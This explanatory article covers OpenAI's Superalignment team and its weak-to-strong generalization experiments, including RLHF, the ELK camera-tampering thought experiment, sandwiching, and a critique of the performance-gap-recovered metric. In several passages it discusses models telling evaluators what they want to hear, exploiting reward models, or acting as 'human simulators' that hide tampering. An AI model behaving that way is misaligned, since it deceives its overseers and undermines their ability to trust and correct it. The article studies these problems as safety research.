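# Weak-to-strong generalization as the research paradigm of OpenAI's Superalignment team

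## The Superalignment team and the problem of supervising smarter models

Weak-to-strong generalization is a machine learning effect in which a large language model trained on the imperfect answers of a smaller, less accurate model often becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and proposed it as a way to study how people can supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, a problem that does not fully exist yet. In their experiments, the small model stands in for the human supervisor and the large model for the smarter system.

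The authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team. "Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. The team treated this as a separate problem from making today's chat assistants behave, because training those assistants requires a person to judge their answers at some point.

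### Pretraining, finetuning and labels

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that turn a text into a prediction. Training adjusts these parameters. In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs the model over an enormous amount of text, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the token the model should predict.

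Pretraining produces a base model, which has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming but only continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model bigger does not in itself remove the difference.

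Finetuning is further training of a base model, on far less data and for a particular purpose. In the simplest case, the data are examples with labels, such as a film review labeled "positive" or a piece of code labeled "buggy". A formula called the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and training changes the parameters to reduce the loss. Training moves the model toward the label it is given, whether or not that label is correct. Researchers call correct labels ground truth. To test the model, they hold some examples back and count how often its predictions on them match the ground truth. Researchers can therefore train a model on bad labels and grade it against good ones, as Burns and colleagues did.

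### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Open-ended requests can't be labeled this way, because there is no single correct way to explain a tax form or apologize to a customer. People can still pick the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices as a training signal. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

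About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of the kind of answers the researchers wanted. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 on these, using roughly 13,000 prompts.

Then came comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records one human preference. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x, y)$. For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

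$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler would choose $y_w$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If the reward model scores the rejected answer higher, the loss is large, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

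Reinforcement learning starts only after this. The model that learned from the demonstrations receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model drifted far from its starting point, because a model trained too hard against a reward model can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

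Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Finetuning took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

### Where the method needs a competent judge

During the reinforcement learning itself, the reward model judges the answers in place of the labelers. It has been trained only to predict which answer a labeler would pick, which is a good guide to which answer is better as long as the labelers can tell. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but labelers need not be infallible, because careless or idiosyncratic choices tend to cancel out over many thousands of comparisons. Errors that labelers share do not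 cancel out. If none of them can spot a certain kind of bug, they give code with that bug good marks, the reward model learns to do the same, and the chat model learns to write such code.

In their 2022 statement of OpenAI's approach, Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu called RLHF's reliance on accurate human evaluation a fundamental limitation. They warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. The criticism came from insiders, as all three had also co-written the InstructGPT paper.

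In the talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*, Burns and Izmailov (2024) described a case in which the method works. A model writes a very short program and states that it multiplies numbers by two. Many people can read the program, see that the statement is true and the code is harmless, and reward the answer. If the model claimed that the program multiplies by four, they would catch the error and penalize the answer.

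Burns and colleagues opened their paper with the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could tell by reading it whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run. But the reviewer can still mark the answer as good, and the training software will treat that mark like any other, without registering that the reviewer couldn't judge the code. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the web page that accompanied the paper, describes people in this position as "weak supervisors", a term also used for the small model in the experiments.

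A reward model that learned from programs humans could check might also judge correctly the programs they could not check, or it might come to favor whatever looks convincing to a reviewer. Burns and colleagues wrote only that it is unclear how the model would generalize, meaning how it would perform on inputs outside its training examples. Leike was blunter, telling Filan (2023) in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he shared the widespread belief that RLHF will not scale, because it assumes that humans understand in detail what the system is doing.

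### The team and its four-year goal

Leike and Sutskever announced the team on July 5, 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike, its head of alignment, had joined in early 2021 after four years at the AI laboratory DeepMind, where he had worked on RLHF and related methods. Their stated goal was to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans. They thought such AI could arrive before the end of the decade.

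The team had about 20 people that summer and grew out of an older alignment group with two halves. One half had worked on OpenAI's current models, and after ChatGPT succeeded, that work moved to other teams and expanded to involve a hundred people or more. The other half, which worked on problems OpenAI did not have yet, became Superalignment.

OpenAI pledged to this effort, over the four years, 20% of the compute (the processing power for training and running models) it had secured by the announcement. Leike told Filan that the secured compute included everything the company already had access to and everything in its purchase orders. Kahn (2024) later reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team never got anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

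The four-year term was a compromise. Leike wanted a period short enough that the work would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly, but long enough to give the team a real chance of success. If AI advanced slowly, the project would overrun, but the problem would be less urgent.

The team planned to align superintelligence indirectly. It would build what OpenAI called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", align that, and then run it on a great deal of compute to work out how to align its more capable successors. Leike, Schulman and Wu had sketched the idea in 2022, arguing that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could move from doing the research to reviewing it.

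Leike expected AI to take over alignment research one task at a time, such as writing the code for an experiment, reading the results, or suggesting what to try next. He expected most of the benefit to come late, when automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks could raise research output a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He hoped to know within two years which techniques could align such a system and to have the system mostly finished within three, leaving the last year for superintelligence itself. The team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, on alignment research and found it not very useful.

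Filan objected that a system that can do original alignment research has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, and that this combination may itself be dangerous. Anyone who could build it safely might have little left for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical matter, and that the system would not need long-run goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and combine the results. He was also willing to give up some capability for safety, since an internal research tool does not have to compete with other companies' products. His reply has some force but does not fully answer the objection. Leike and his co-authors had acknowledged in 2022 that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they are not properly aligned.

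Even if the plan went well, a few dozen people would have to rely on far more research than they could read, which is the same problem as with the million lines of code. The announcement set out three tasks in response. The team would develop a training method that still works when humans cannot evaluate the output, check the resulting model's behavior and internal workings for problems, and test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

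The team pursued two lines of work on the training method. The first, scalable oversight, gives the human judge help from AI. For instance, a second model might write a critique that points to a bug, and a person who would never have found the bug can often confirm it. The second, which the announcement listed as "generalization", concerns the cases that no human looks at, with or without help. It aims to understand and control how a model extends what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise.

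Leike came to this second line late. He told Filan that he had originally wanted to avoid depending on generalization. Humans would check a random sample of everything the AI did, so that the unchecked cases would resemble the checked ones. Neural networks behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data, and researchers poorly understand why. Leike now wanted to know what would become possible if they did understand it, and Sutskever had also been pressing this question. By July 2023 a small new group, with Collin Burns as its driving force, was running experiments. The group split existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and harder ones, and looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set.

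This group, the Superalignment Generalization team, produced the Superalignment team's first paper, released in December 2023. Ten of its twelve authors share the primary credit: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Burns, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Pavel Izmailov, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. The other two are Leike and Sutskever. Burns had come to OpenAI from doctoral study at Berkeley, with an interest in making language models honest without human labels. Izmailov had just finished a doctorate at New York University, where he worked on how neural networks learn and generalize. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people by Kahn's count.

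## Why small models were chosen to stand in for human supervisors

In 2023 the Superalignment team had no superhuman model to experiment on. Burns pointed out in a talk the week the paper was released that even with such a model, researchers would not have known how to measure whether it was aligned. For example, they could not evaluate a method for training a system to write good million-line programs if they could not tell which programs were good.

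Alignment researchers had mostly studied how to supervise smarter systems in one of two ways. Some worked on theory and toy problems, reasoning about what a much smarter system might do wrong. This work addressed the right problem but had no experiments to correct mistaken ideas, and Burns thought such correction had been essential to machine learning's progress over the previous decade. Others ran experiments on the models of the day with people as supervisors, as in the InstructGPT work. These experiments gave quick, measurable results, but the people could mostly judge the answers competently, so the experiments left out the difficulty the team cared about, which was supervising models whose answers people can't reliably judge.

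The team kept the arrangement of a weaker supervisor and a stronger model, but used less capable versions of both. A model about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stands in for the human, and GPT-4 stands in for the superhuman system. People can already do the tasks, so the researchers have the correct answers and can measure how well GPT-4 did. The milestone Burns set was to align GPT-4 as well as OpenAI already had, but with GPT-2 as the only supervisor and no human involved. He added that reaching it would not be a solution.

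Using small models as supervisors also had practical advantages. Burns and colleagues noted that the experiment works with any pair of models, so a university group can run it on small ones, and that results come back fast without human participants. Burns openly tried to recruit researchers, telling an audience that included many machine learning researchers that they needed no background in alignment, and that whether a student can outperform its teacher is a natural question even for people who don't care about alignment. This convenience doesn't establish that the experiment is relevant to the real problem, since an experiment can be easy because it leaves out the hard part. Burns and colleagues claimed only that the setup removes one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem, and that others remain.

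### What the supervisor has to supply

The approach depends on the claim that a model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining. Burns and colleagues argued that, intuitively, a model that can generate complicated code should also know whether that code does what the user asked. Here, "know" means that the numbers the model computes while reading the code contain the answer in some form, whether or not its output ever reflects it. Elicitation means getting that answer out of the model rather than teaching it something new.

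If the claim is right, the supervisor has a much easier job, because they don't need to understand security holes, for example, well enough to teach the model what they are. They only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts it should report. Labels that are often wrong may be enough for that, as long as they match the intended concept better than any other.

Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels does not obviously elicit what the strong model knows. Suppose a supervisor marks 10,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 7,000 of them right. A student that accurately reports which programs are safe will agree with 7,000 of the labels, while a student that predicts the supervisor's verdicts, mistakes included, will agree with all 10,000 and have a lower loss. Elicitation works only if training produces the first student anyway, presumably because the model already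 learned the concept of safe code in pretraining but would have to learn the supervisor's particular mistakes from scratch. Burns told his audience that he had conflicting intuitions about which student would result, because deep learning had often generalized better than expected, but the strong model was "literally just being trained to imitate" the weak one.

A listener at the OpenAI Forum event in 2024 objected that a weak teacher must eventually run out of useful things to tell a strong student. Burns and Izmailov replied with the elicitation argument. Izmailov said that a superhuman model should come out of pretraining with a good understanding of what causes harm or what makes code safe, and that the role of humans is to extract this understanding. He conceded that human labels might leave the intended concept ambiguous in borderline cases, but hoped that some concepts are clear enough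 to be elicited with imperfect labels. Burns preferred to frame the argument in terms of honesty, saying that a model that is actively deceiving someone should know it is doing so, and so training only has to get it to admit this. Their co-author Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that superhuman systems should "know" whether they are acting safely.

These are appeals to intuition, as the paper's wording makes clear. Doing a task well and judging whether it was done well are different abilities, and a model might learn the first without representing the second in any form that training can elicit. It is plausible that a model has such a representation for familiar concepts that are common in the pretraining text, but much less certain for judgments that no human has ever made.

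### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the theoretical version of the problem about two years before the paper, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined an AI that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a given series of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen regardless of what happens in the room. To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to take the tampering into account, but the tampering isn't visible in the footage. The question is how to train the AI to report the tampering. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

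In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. People train the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple situations in which they are sure of the answer. The AI might learn to translate its own understanding of events into human terms, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls direct translation. It might instead become a "human simulator", which answers with what a human would conclude from the footage. Both get every training question right, but their answers differ if a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond. The footage then looks exactly as it would if the diamond were safe, so the human simulator answers as if it were, as ARC's *ELK prize results* explains.

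Burns and colleagues studied almost the same failure. As they noted, a student that reproduces its supervisor's errors is a human simulator with a small model in the human's place. But they changed the standard of success. ARC was looking for a method that works under worst-case assumptions, so a single plausible story of failure counts heavily against a proposal. In OpenAI's experiments, a student may fail on some examples, and the researchers count how many. They can also measure how often the student repeats the supervisor's errors. This made the thought experiment measurable, but a good average is weak evidence about the hacked camera, the rare case where the two kinds of AI differ.

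The experiment's design is closer to an earlier proposal by Cotra, who co-wrote the ARC report. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts from the example of GPT-3 and health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it continued the prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra proposed that researchers look for such gaps between what a model could do and what people could get it to do, and practice closing them before the stakes rose.

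Cotra's method, sandwiching, uses a model that is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, expert programmers might first train a coding model to solve short puzzles. Researchers would then look for a way for people who can't program to get the model to the same level. She suggested doing the same with questions in economics or physics, and with translation between English and French, supervised by people who barely know one of the languages. In the comments on her post, she agreed with a commenter that the experts must take no part in the second training process, so that their work serves only as the benchmark.

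OpenAI's experiment has the same structure, with a weak supervisor, a capable model, and a benchmark that shows what good supervision would have achieved, but it leaves out the people. Cotra had written that a project that doesn't deal with humans "probably doesn't count". She reasoned that a task is probably not "fuzzy" enough to pose the real problem if researchers can reach superhuman performance on it without human feedback, or if a dataset already demonstrates what they want. Most of the 2023 tasks would fail that test because they are chess puzzles and standard datasets with known answers. The exception is predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, and weak supervision worked worst on that task.

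The other change is that OpenAI's experiment holds the quality of the supervision fixed and measures how far the strong model exceeds it. Cotra had expected the less capable people to need help, for instance from models that explain technical terms or from procedures that split a problem among many workers.

A commenter on Cotra's post raised an objection that applies to both designs, comparing sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants, the owner has only a rough idea of what they want and no legal expertise, and centuries of practice have not produced a good solution. Similarly, a model may learn an excellent concept of secure code from pretraining, but it can't learn from pretraining what a particular supervisor is trying to achieve. It has to learn that from the labels, so elicitation works only to the extent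 that the labels convey the supervisor's goal.

Sandwiching is also slow. Researchers have to design a procedure that non-experts can follow, find people to try it, and repeat it often enough to get a reliable average, which usually takes weeks. In 2022 Sam Bowman, an AI researcher on sabbatical at Anthropic, considered when a deliberately weakened language model could replace the non-expert. He called this artificial sandwiching, and it cut the time for an experiment to hours. But Bowman saw that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should ask the stronger one to do the task and accept the result, and researchers learn nothing about oversight. Some of his examples therefore included a conflict, such as a debate in which one of the strong models has to argue for a wrong answer.

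The 2023 experiment makes Bowman's substitution, but the small model supplies training labels and does not interact with the large one. Researchers could still simply ask the large model, even though it is only a base model, and an audience member at Burns's talk wondered whether that would work better. Burns replied that asking was competitive for the very largest models, at least on some types of task, but did significantly worse for smaller ones. Bowman's catch therefore still applied, and it became more relevant as models improved.

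Before he joined OpenAI, Burns worked on elicitation without a supervisor. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses only a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. The method searches for a direction among them, roughly a weighted sum, that gives opposite results for a statement and its negation, since the two have opposite truth values. If the sum indicates that "Paris is in France" is probably true, it should indicate that "Paris is not in France" is probably false. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give incorrect answers.

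The 4% gain is modest, but the test with misleading prompts matters for the elicitation argument because it shows a case in which a model's activations contained the right answer while its output was wrong. The 2023 work still aimed to separate a model's knowledge from its output, but it no longer excluded labels. Even bad labels give some information about which concept the supervisor has in mind. Consistency alone can't identify that concept, since the opinions of a consistent but mistaken person would also pass a consistency test. Burns and colleagues still listed consistency among the properties that future methods might use.

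Outside alignment, machine learning researchers had trained student models on the outputs of teacher models for years, but the student was rarely much more capable than its teacher. The paper mentions two exceptions in which the student was at least the teacher's equal. In both, the student also received correct labels, and it started from random parameters, so it had no pretrained knowledge to elicit. Research on learning from unreliable labels was also relevant, but much of it assumes that errors are random. A small model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct.

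### Choosing an experiment for a future problem

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues discussed how to study a problem that does not exist yet. They thought researchers had to solve it in advance because even one failure with a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic. They offered six practices, which they said were not a complete answer. Most are easier to follow with small models as supervisors than with people, though not all for the same reason.

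One goal was to make the setup analogous to humans supervising superhuman models, meaning that its results shouldn't depend on assumptions that will stop holding later. Ordinary RLHF experiments fall short of this because they assume a competent judge. Using a GPT-2-level supervisor avoids that assumption, but so would using a group of eight-year-olds, whose mistakes might well resemble those of adult supervisors more closely than a language model's do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommended having third graders supervise the strongest models as a check on the results. As far as the analogy goes, unskilled humans would also be a good choice, and small models were used mainly because they are faster and cheaper.

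Researchers should list the assumptions on which their results depend. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" names two main differences between its experiment and the real problem, and adds several assumptions about how AI will develop. Using a small model as the supervisor makes part of this task easier, because the experimenters know what data they trained it on and can run it again under identical conditions. Human participants get tired, look things up, and differ in ways that nobody records.

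Small models have their clearest advantage over human supervisors in sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the results change. The team could vary the supervisor's size over many orders of magnitude of computing power. It could also control how often a simulated supervisor was wrong and on which examples, which it could not do with people. Starting from correct labels, the researchers flipped enough of them to match a small model's error rate. They chose the labels at random in one version, those on the longest texts in another, and those that the strong model would have got right with the most confidence in a third.

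The fourth practice is to avoid techniques that will probably fail for superhuman models, which is why the team mostly trained its models rather than just prompting them. A prompt with a few worked examples encourages a model to predict how a human-written text would continue. The team argued that finetuning instead encourages it to output what it has learned, regardless of how it learned it. For tasks that no human text does well, only finetuning looks promising. This is a conjecture about future systems, which the team presented as an intuition. It has little bearing on the choice of supervisor, except that finetuning uses many labels and a small model can produce them at almost no cost.

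The researchers also wanted the work to be useful today, which they saw as a sign that it was on the right track. They suggested aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make alignment simpler and cheaper because no humans would be needed. They also warned that alignment researchers often put usefulness first and lose sight of the future problem of aligning superhuman models.

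Researchers should update their experiments and recheck old findings as they learn what future models look like. The team planned to revise its setup if pretrained language models stopped being the dominant approach. Rerunning an experiment with new models is much faster than recruiting new human participants, but the team had only five months to do this before OpenAI dissolved it.

### What the method was for

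Burns and colleagues adopted the team's existing plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and they saw weak-to-strong generalization as one of several techniques for aligning it, alongside RLHF and scalable oversight. They expected the automated researcher to already be superhuman in some important respects, so they doubted that RLHF would be enough.

Burns expected the weak supervisor in the eventual application to be a human rather than a small model, although a model could fill the role if that worked better. He was correcting a listener at the OpenAI Forum who had understood the idea as aligning a weak model first and then using it to align a stronger one, and who worried about whether the good properties would carry over. Humans would instead have to communicate the desired behavior to a system more capable than themselves.

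The paper lists four judgments that such supervisors might try to elicit from a model: whether an AI system's behavior endangers people's lives or well-being, whether a statement in ordinary language is true, whether a system has faithfully followed a user's instruction, and whether a piece of code is free of vulnerabilities and backdoors and safe to run. The paper classes the second as honesty, because the goal is for the model to report what it believes, even when that belief is mistaken. Burns thought that fully eliciting any one of several of these judgments would be enough for alignment, and he left it to experiments to show which was easiest. The paper's ideal is to elicit several related judgments and check them against one another.

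All four are judgments about something that already exists, such as a statement or a program. The yes-or-no datasets in the experiments therefore match the intended use more closely than they might seem to, since a model can reliably judge whether code is safe without having to write any.

How reliable the verdicts must be depends on how people use them. In the most ambitious use, developers would turn the elicited judgment into a reward model and train another system against it, so the judgment would have to hold up under sustained reinforcement learning. Burns also mentioned a classifier that screens a system's behavior while it is running. The least demanding use is an "oracle" that researchers question by hand while they look for something better. The authors left open whether elicited judgments would be robust enough to serve as a reward model.

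People would also have to decide whether to trust the verdicts without correct answers to compare them with. When an audience member raised this at his 2023 talk, Burns suggested checking how tightly the labels constrain the result. If several ways of generalizing fit the labels but give different answers on new cases, nobody should rely on the one that training happened to produce. He called this mostly future work.

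Burns did not expect generalization to be enough on its own. At the Forum, he said scalable oversight might take researchers two-thirds of the way and weak-to-strong methods the last third, or the other way round.

The larger plan of using human-level AI to do alignment work continued after the Superalignment team ended. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "alignment bootstrapping" and describes it as a central feature of DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety plans and of several plans by individual researchers. Its author doubts that companies will spend their resources on it once human-level AI exists.

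## How the experiment works and what the performance gap recovered measures

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models and compared their accuracy on the same test examples. They first split the task's training data in half and finetuned a small base model, the weak supervisor, on one half with the correct labels. Its predictions on the other half became the weak labels. The researchers used separate halves because a supervisor would get many of its own training examples right from memory, so its labels would overstate its ability. For the same reason, they kept examples that shared a question or passage in the same half in the language datasets.

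Next, they finetuned a large base model, the strong student, on the newly labeled half, using the weak labels instead of the correct ones. In most of the tasks, the weak labels are probabilities. If the supervisor gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, the student trains toward 70%, so the label also conveys how sure the supervisor was.

Finally, the researchers finetuned another copy of the large base model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which they intended to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task. Since the student and the ceiling model start out identical, a difference in their accuracy should come from the labels.

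The language models all come from one family that shares GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family that is roughly as capable as GPT-2. The models OpenAI released as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not part of the family. Using one family makes the comparison cleaner, because supervisor and student learned from the same text and differ mainly in scale.

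The team turned a base model into a yes-or-no classifier by replacing its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs two numbers. They initialized the new layer with the parameters for the tokens "0" and "1", then trained the whole model.

### The three kinds of task

The largest group of tasks consists of 22 public language datasets on subjects including ethics, common sense, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another. The team turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice science question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one possible answer to be judged correct or incorrect. The team kept the numbers of right and wrong answers equal, so guessing scores 50%.

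The Superalignment team chose its training settings using smaller models and eight of the datasets, and did not tune on GPT-4 or most of the other datasets. Citing confidentiality, the team replaced the datasets' names with numbers in the charts, so readers can't tell which subjects had good results.

The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess. The model receives the game's moves up to the puzzle position and has to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000 for the student, and the researchers tested all the models on 5,000 more. The weak label is a single move, the one to which the supervisor gives the highest probability, so the student gets no information about how confident the supervisor was. The pretraining data included chess games by fairly strong players (rated 1800 or higher), but the moves people made in those games are often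 not the best ones.

For the third task, the team used its own data for training ChatGPT's reward models. Given a conversation and two candidate replies, the models predict which reply a human labeler preferred, as InstructGPT's reward model does. The team measured only how often the models predicted the labeler's choice, and did not train a chatbot against the resulting reward model.

In this task, a "correct" answer is one that matches a single person's preference, which is a weaker standard than correctness in chess. If ChatGPT's labelers disagreed as often as InstructGPT's did, even a ceiling model that has learned everything there is to learn will score far below 100%.

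### Performance gap recovered

The researchers combined the three accuracies into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). If $W$ is the accuracy of the weak supervisor, $S$ that of the strong student and $C$ the strong ceiling, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor and above 1 if the student beats the ceiling.

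In an image experiment in the paper's appendix, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that Sutskever had helped create. It labeled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The researchers chose them because they had never been trained on classification labels, which avoids the objection that a student may already have learned the task from human examples in pretraining.

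They left the DINO models' parameters unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probes trained on 40,000 images, and another 10,000 served as the test. AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right. The larger DINO model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{64.2 - 56.6}{74.9 - 56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 41.5\%$$

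The smaller DINO model reached 60.7% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels, and its ceiling was 63.7%. It recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling, which is a PGR of 57.8% when calculated from unrounded accuracies.

So the larger student is the better classifier, despite its lower PGR. Moving to the larger model raised the ceiling by 11.2 points but the student's accuracy by only 3.5. For the supervision problem, the student's shortfall matters more than its accuracy. The larger student finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the smaller one. PGR reflects this shortfall relative to the size of the gap, so it is a poor guide to how accurate a model is.

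A better supervisor can also lower PGR. If AlexNet had scored 62% and the larger student had still reached 64.2%, the student would have recovered 2.2 points of a 12.9-point gap, or 17%. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

### Small gaps

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so it magnifies any noise in the student's accuracy. An error of $\varepsilon$ in $S$ becomes an error of $\varepsilon/(C - W)$ in PGR. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a text classification experiment in which the student's accuracy was 77.5% ± 0.9 points and its PGR was 42.1% ± 4.2 points. The error in PGR is tolerable because the gap was about 21 points. With a gap of one point, the same noise would have moved PGR by 90 points in either direction.

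In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gaps. They trained reward models on weak labels, with Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Qwen3-8B (8 billion) as the student. On Anthropic Helpful, a dataset of human judgments about which of two replies is more helpful, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling model 71.31%. This gap of 0.26 points was smaller than the standard deviations over three training runs (0.65 points for the supervisor and 0.72 for the ceiling), so it is not clear that there was any gap to recover.

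They tried four ways of training the student:

| Training method | Student's accuracy | Gain over supervisor (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning (no added method) | 71.50% | +0.45 | 173% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 72.77% | +1.72 | 662% |
| SEAM | 67.63% | −3.42 | −1,315% |
| ANCHOR | 73.80% | +2.75 | 1,058% |

The OpenAI paper's auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for agreeing with its own confident predictions. In SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons and the weak model then picks the label. ANCHOR, the group's own method, penalizes the student for drifting away from its pretrained internal representations. The accuracies differ by about six points, while the performance gap recovered (PGR) values differ by more than 2,000.

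Le and colleagues included PGR so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones, but they warned about its behavior when the gap is small and reported the raw gain in points next to it. I think that's the right practice in general, because a second number takes little space.

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with open models and avoided the problem by dropping four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling were all practically perfect. The team calculated PGR from ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so its results aren't directly comparable with PGRs based on accuracy. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their 22 datasets, which keeps a single dataset with a tiny gap from dominating the result.

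### How high the ceiling is

The performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on how well the ceiling model was trained. On a subset of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. Either figure could be taken as a measure of what the model knows. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a student 68%. The student's PGR is 67% if the ceiling is 72%, but 36% if the ceiling is 82%. A research group that trains its ceiling model poorly will therefore report a higher PGR.

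The OpenAI team dealt with one case of this in the preference task, where they tried an extra round of training on the text of the conversations and replies, without the labelers' choices. This made both the students and the models trained on correct labels more accurate, so the team gave the ceiling model the extra round too. PGR still rose. If they had kept the old ceiling, they would have counted a general improvement in the model as an improvement in weak supervision.

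Students can also beat the ceiling by more than noise would explain. Using Llama models, Le and colleagues trained a student on weak labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about which of two replies is safer. The student beat its supervisor by 4.91 points, while the ceiling model beat the supervisor by only about 3.4, so the PGR was 146%. The ceiling therefore understated what the model could do. The human labels may contain errors that the supervisor's probabilities smoothed out, or the training settings may have suited the ceiling model badly.

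### Errors that an average hides

PGR depends on three averages, so it can't distinguish students that make different mistakes but have the same score. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the supervisor gets 70 right and the ceiling model 90. One student corrects 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors and copies the other 20. Another corrects 20 and copies 10, but gets 10 questions wrong that the supervisor got right. Both students score 80, so both have a PGR of 50%.

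The supervisor could catch the second student's 10 new errors because it would disagree with them, but it would catch none of the first student's errors because it makes all of them itself. To distinguish such cases, Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor. In this example, the first student agrees with the supervisor on 90 questions and the second on 70.

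PGR also counts every test example equally, so a rare but disastrous mistake lowers it no more than a trivial one. Researchers usually measure it on test examples from the same dataset as the training examples, but Le and colleagues also tested students on other datasets. A student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss had a PGR above 1,500% on that dataset, but did 0.39 points worse than its supervisor on another dataset about harmless replies.

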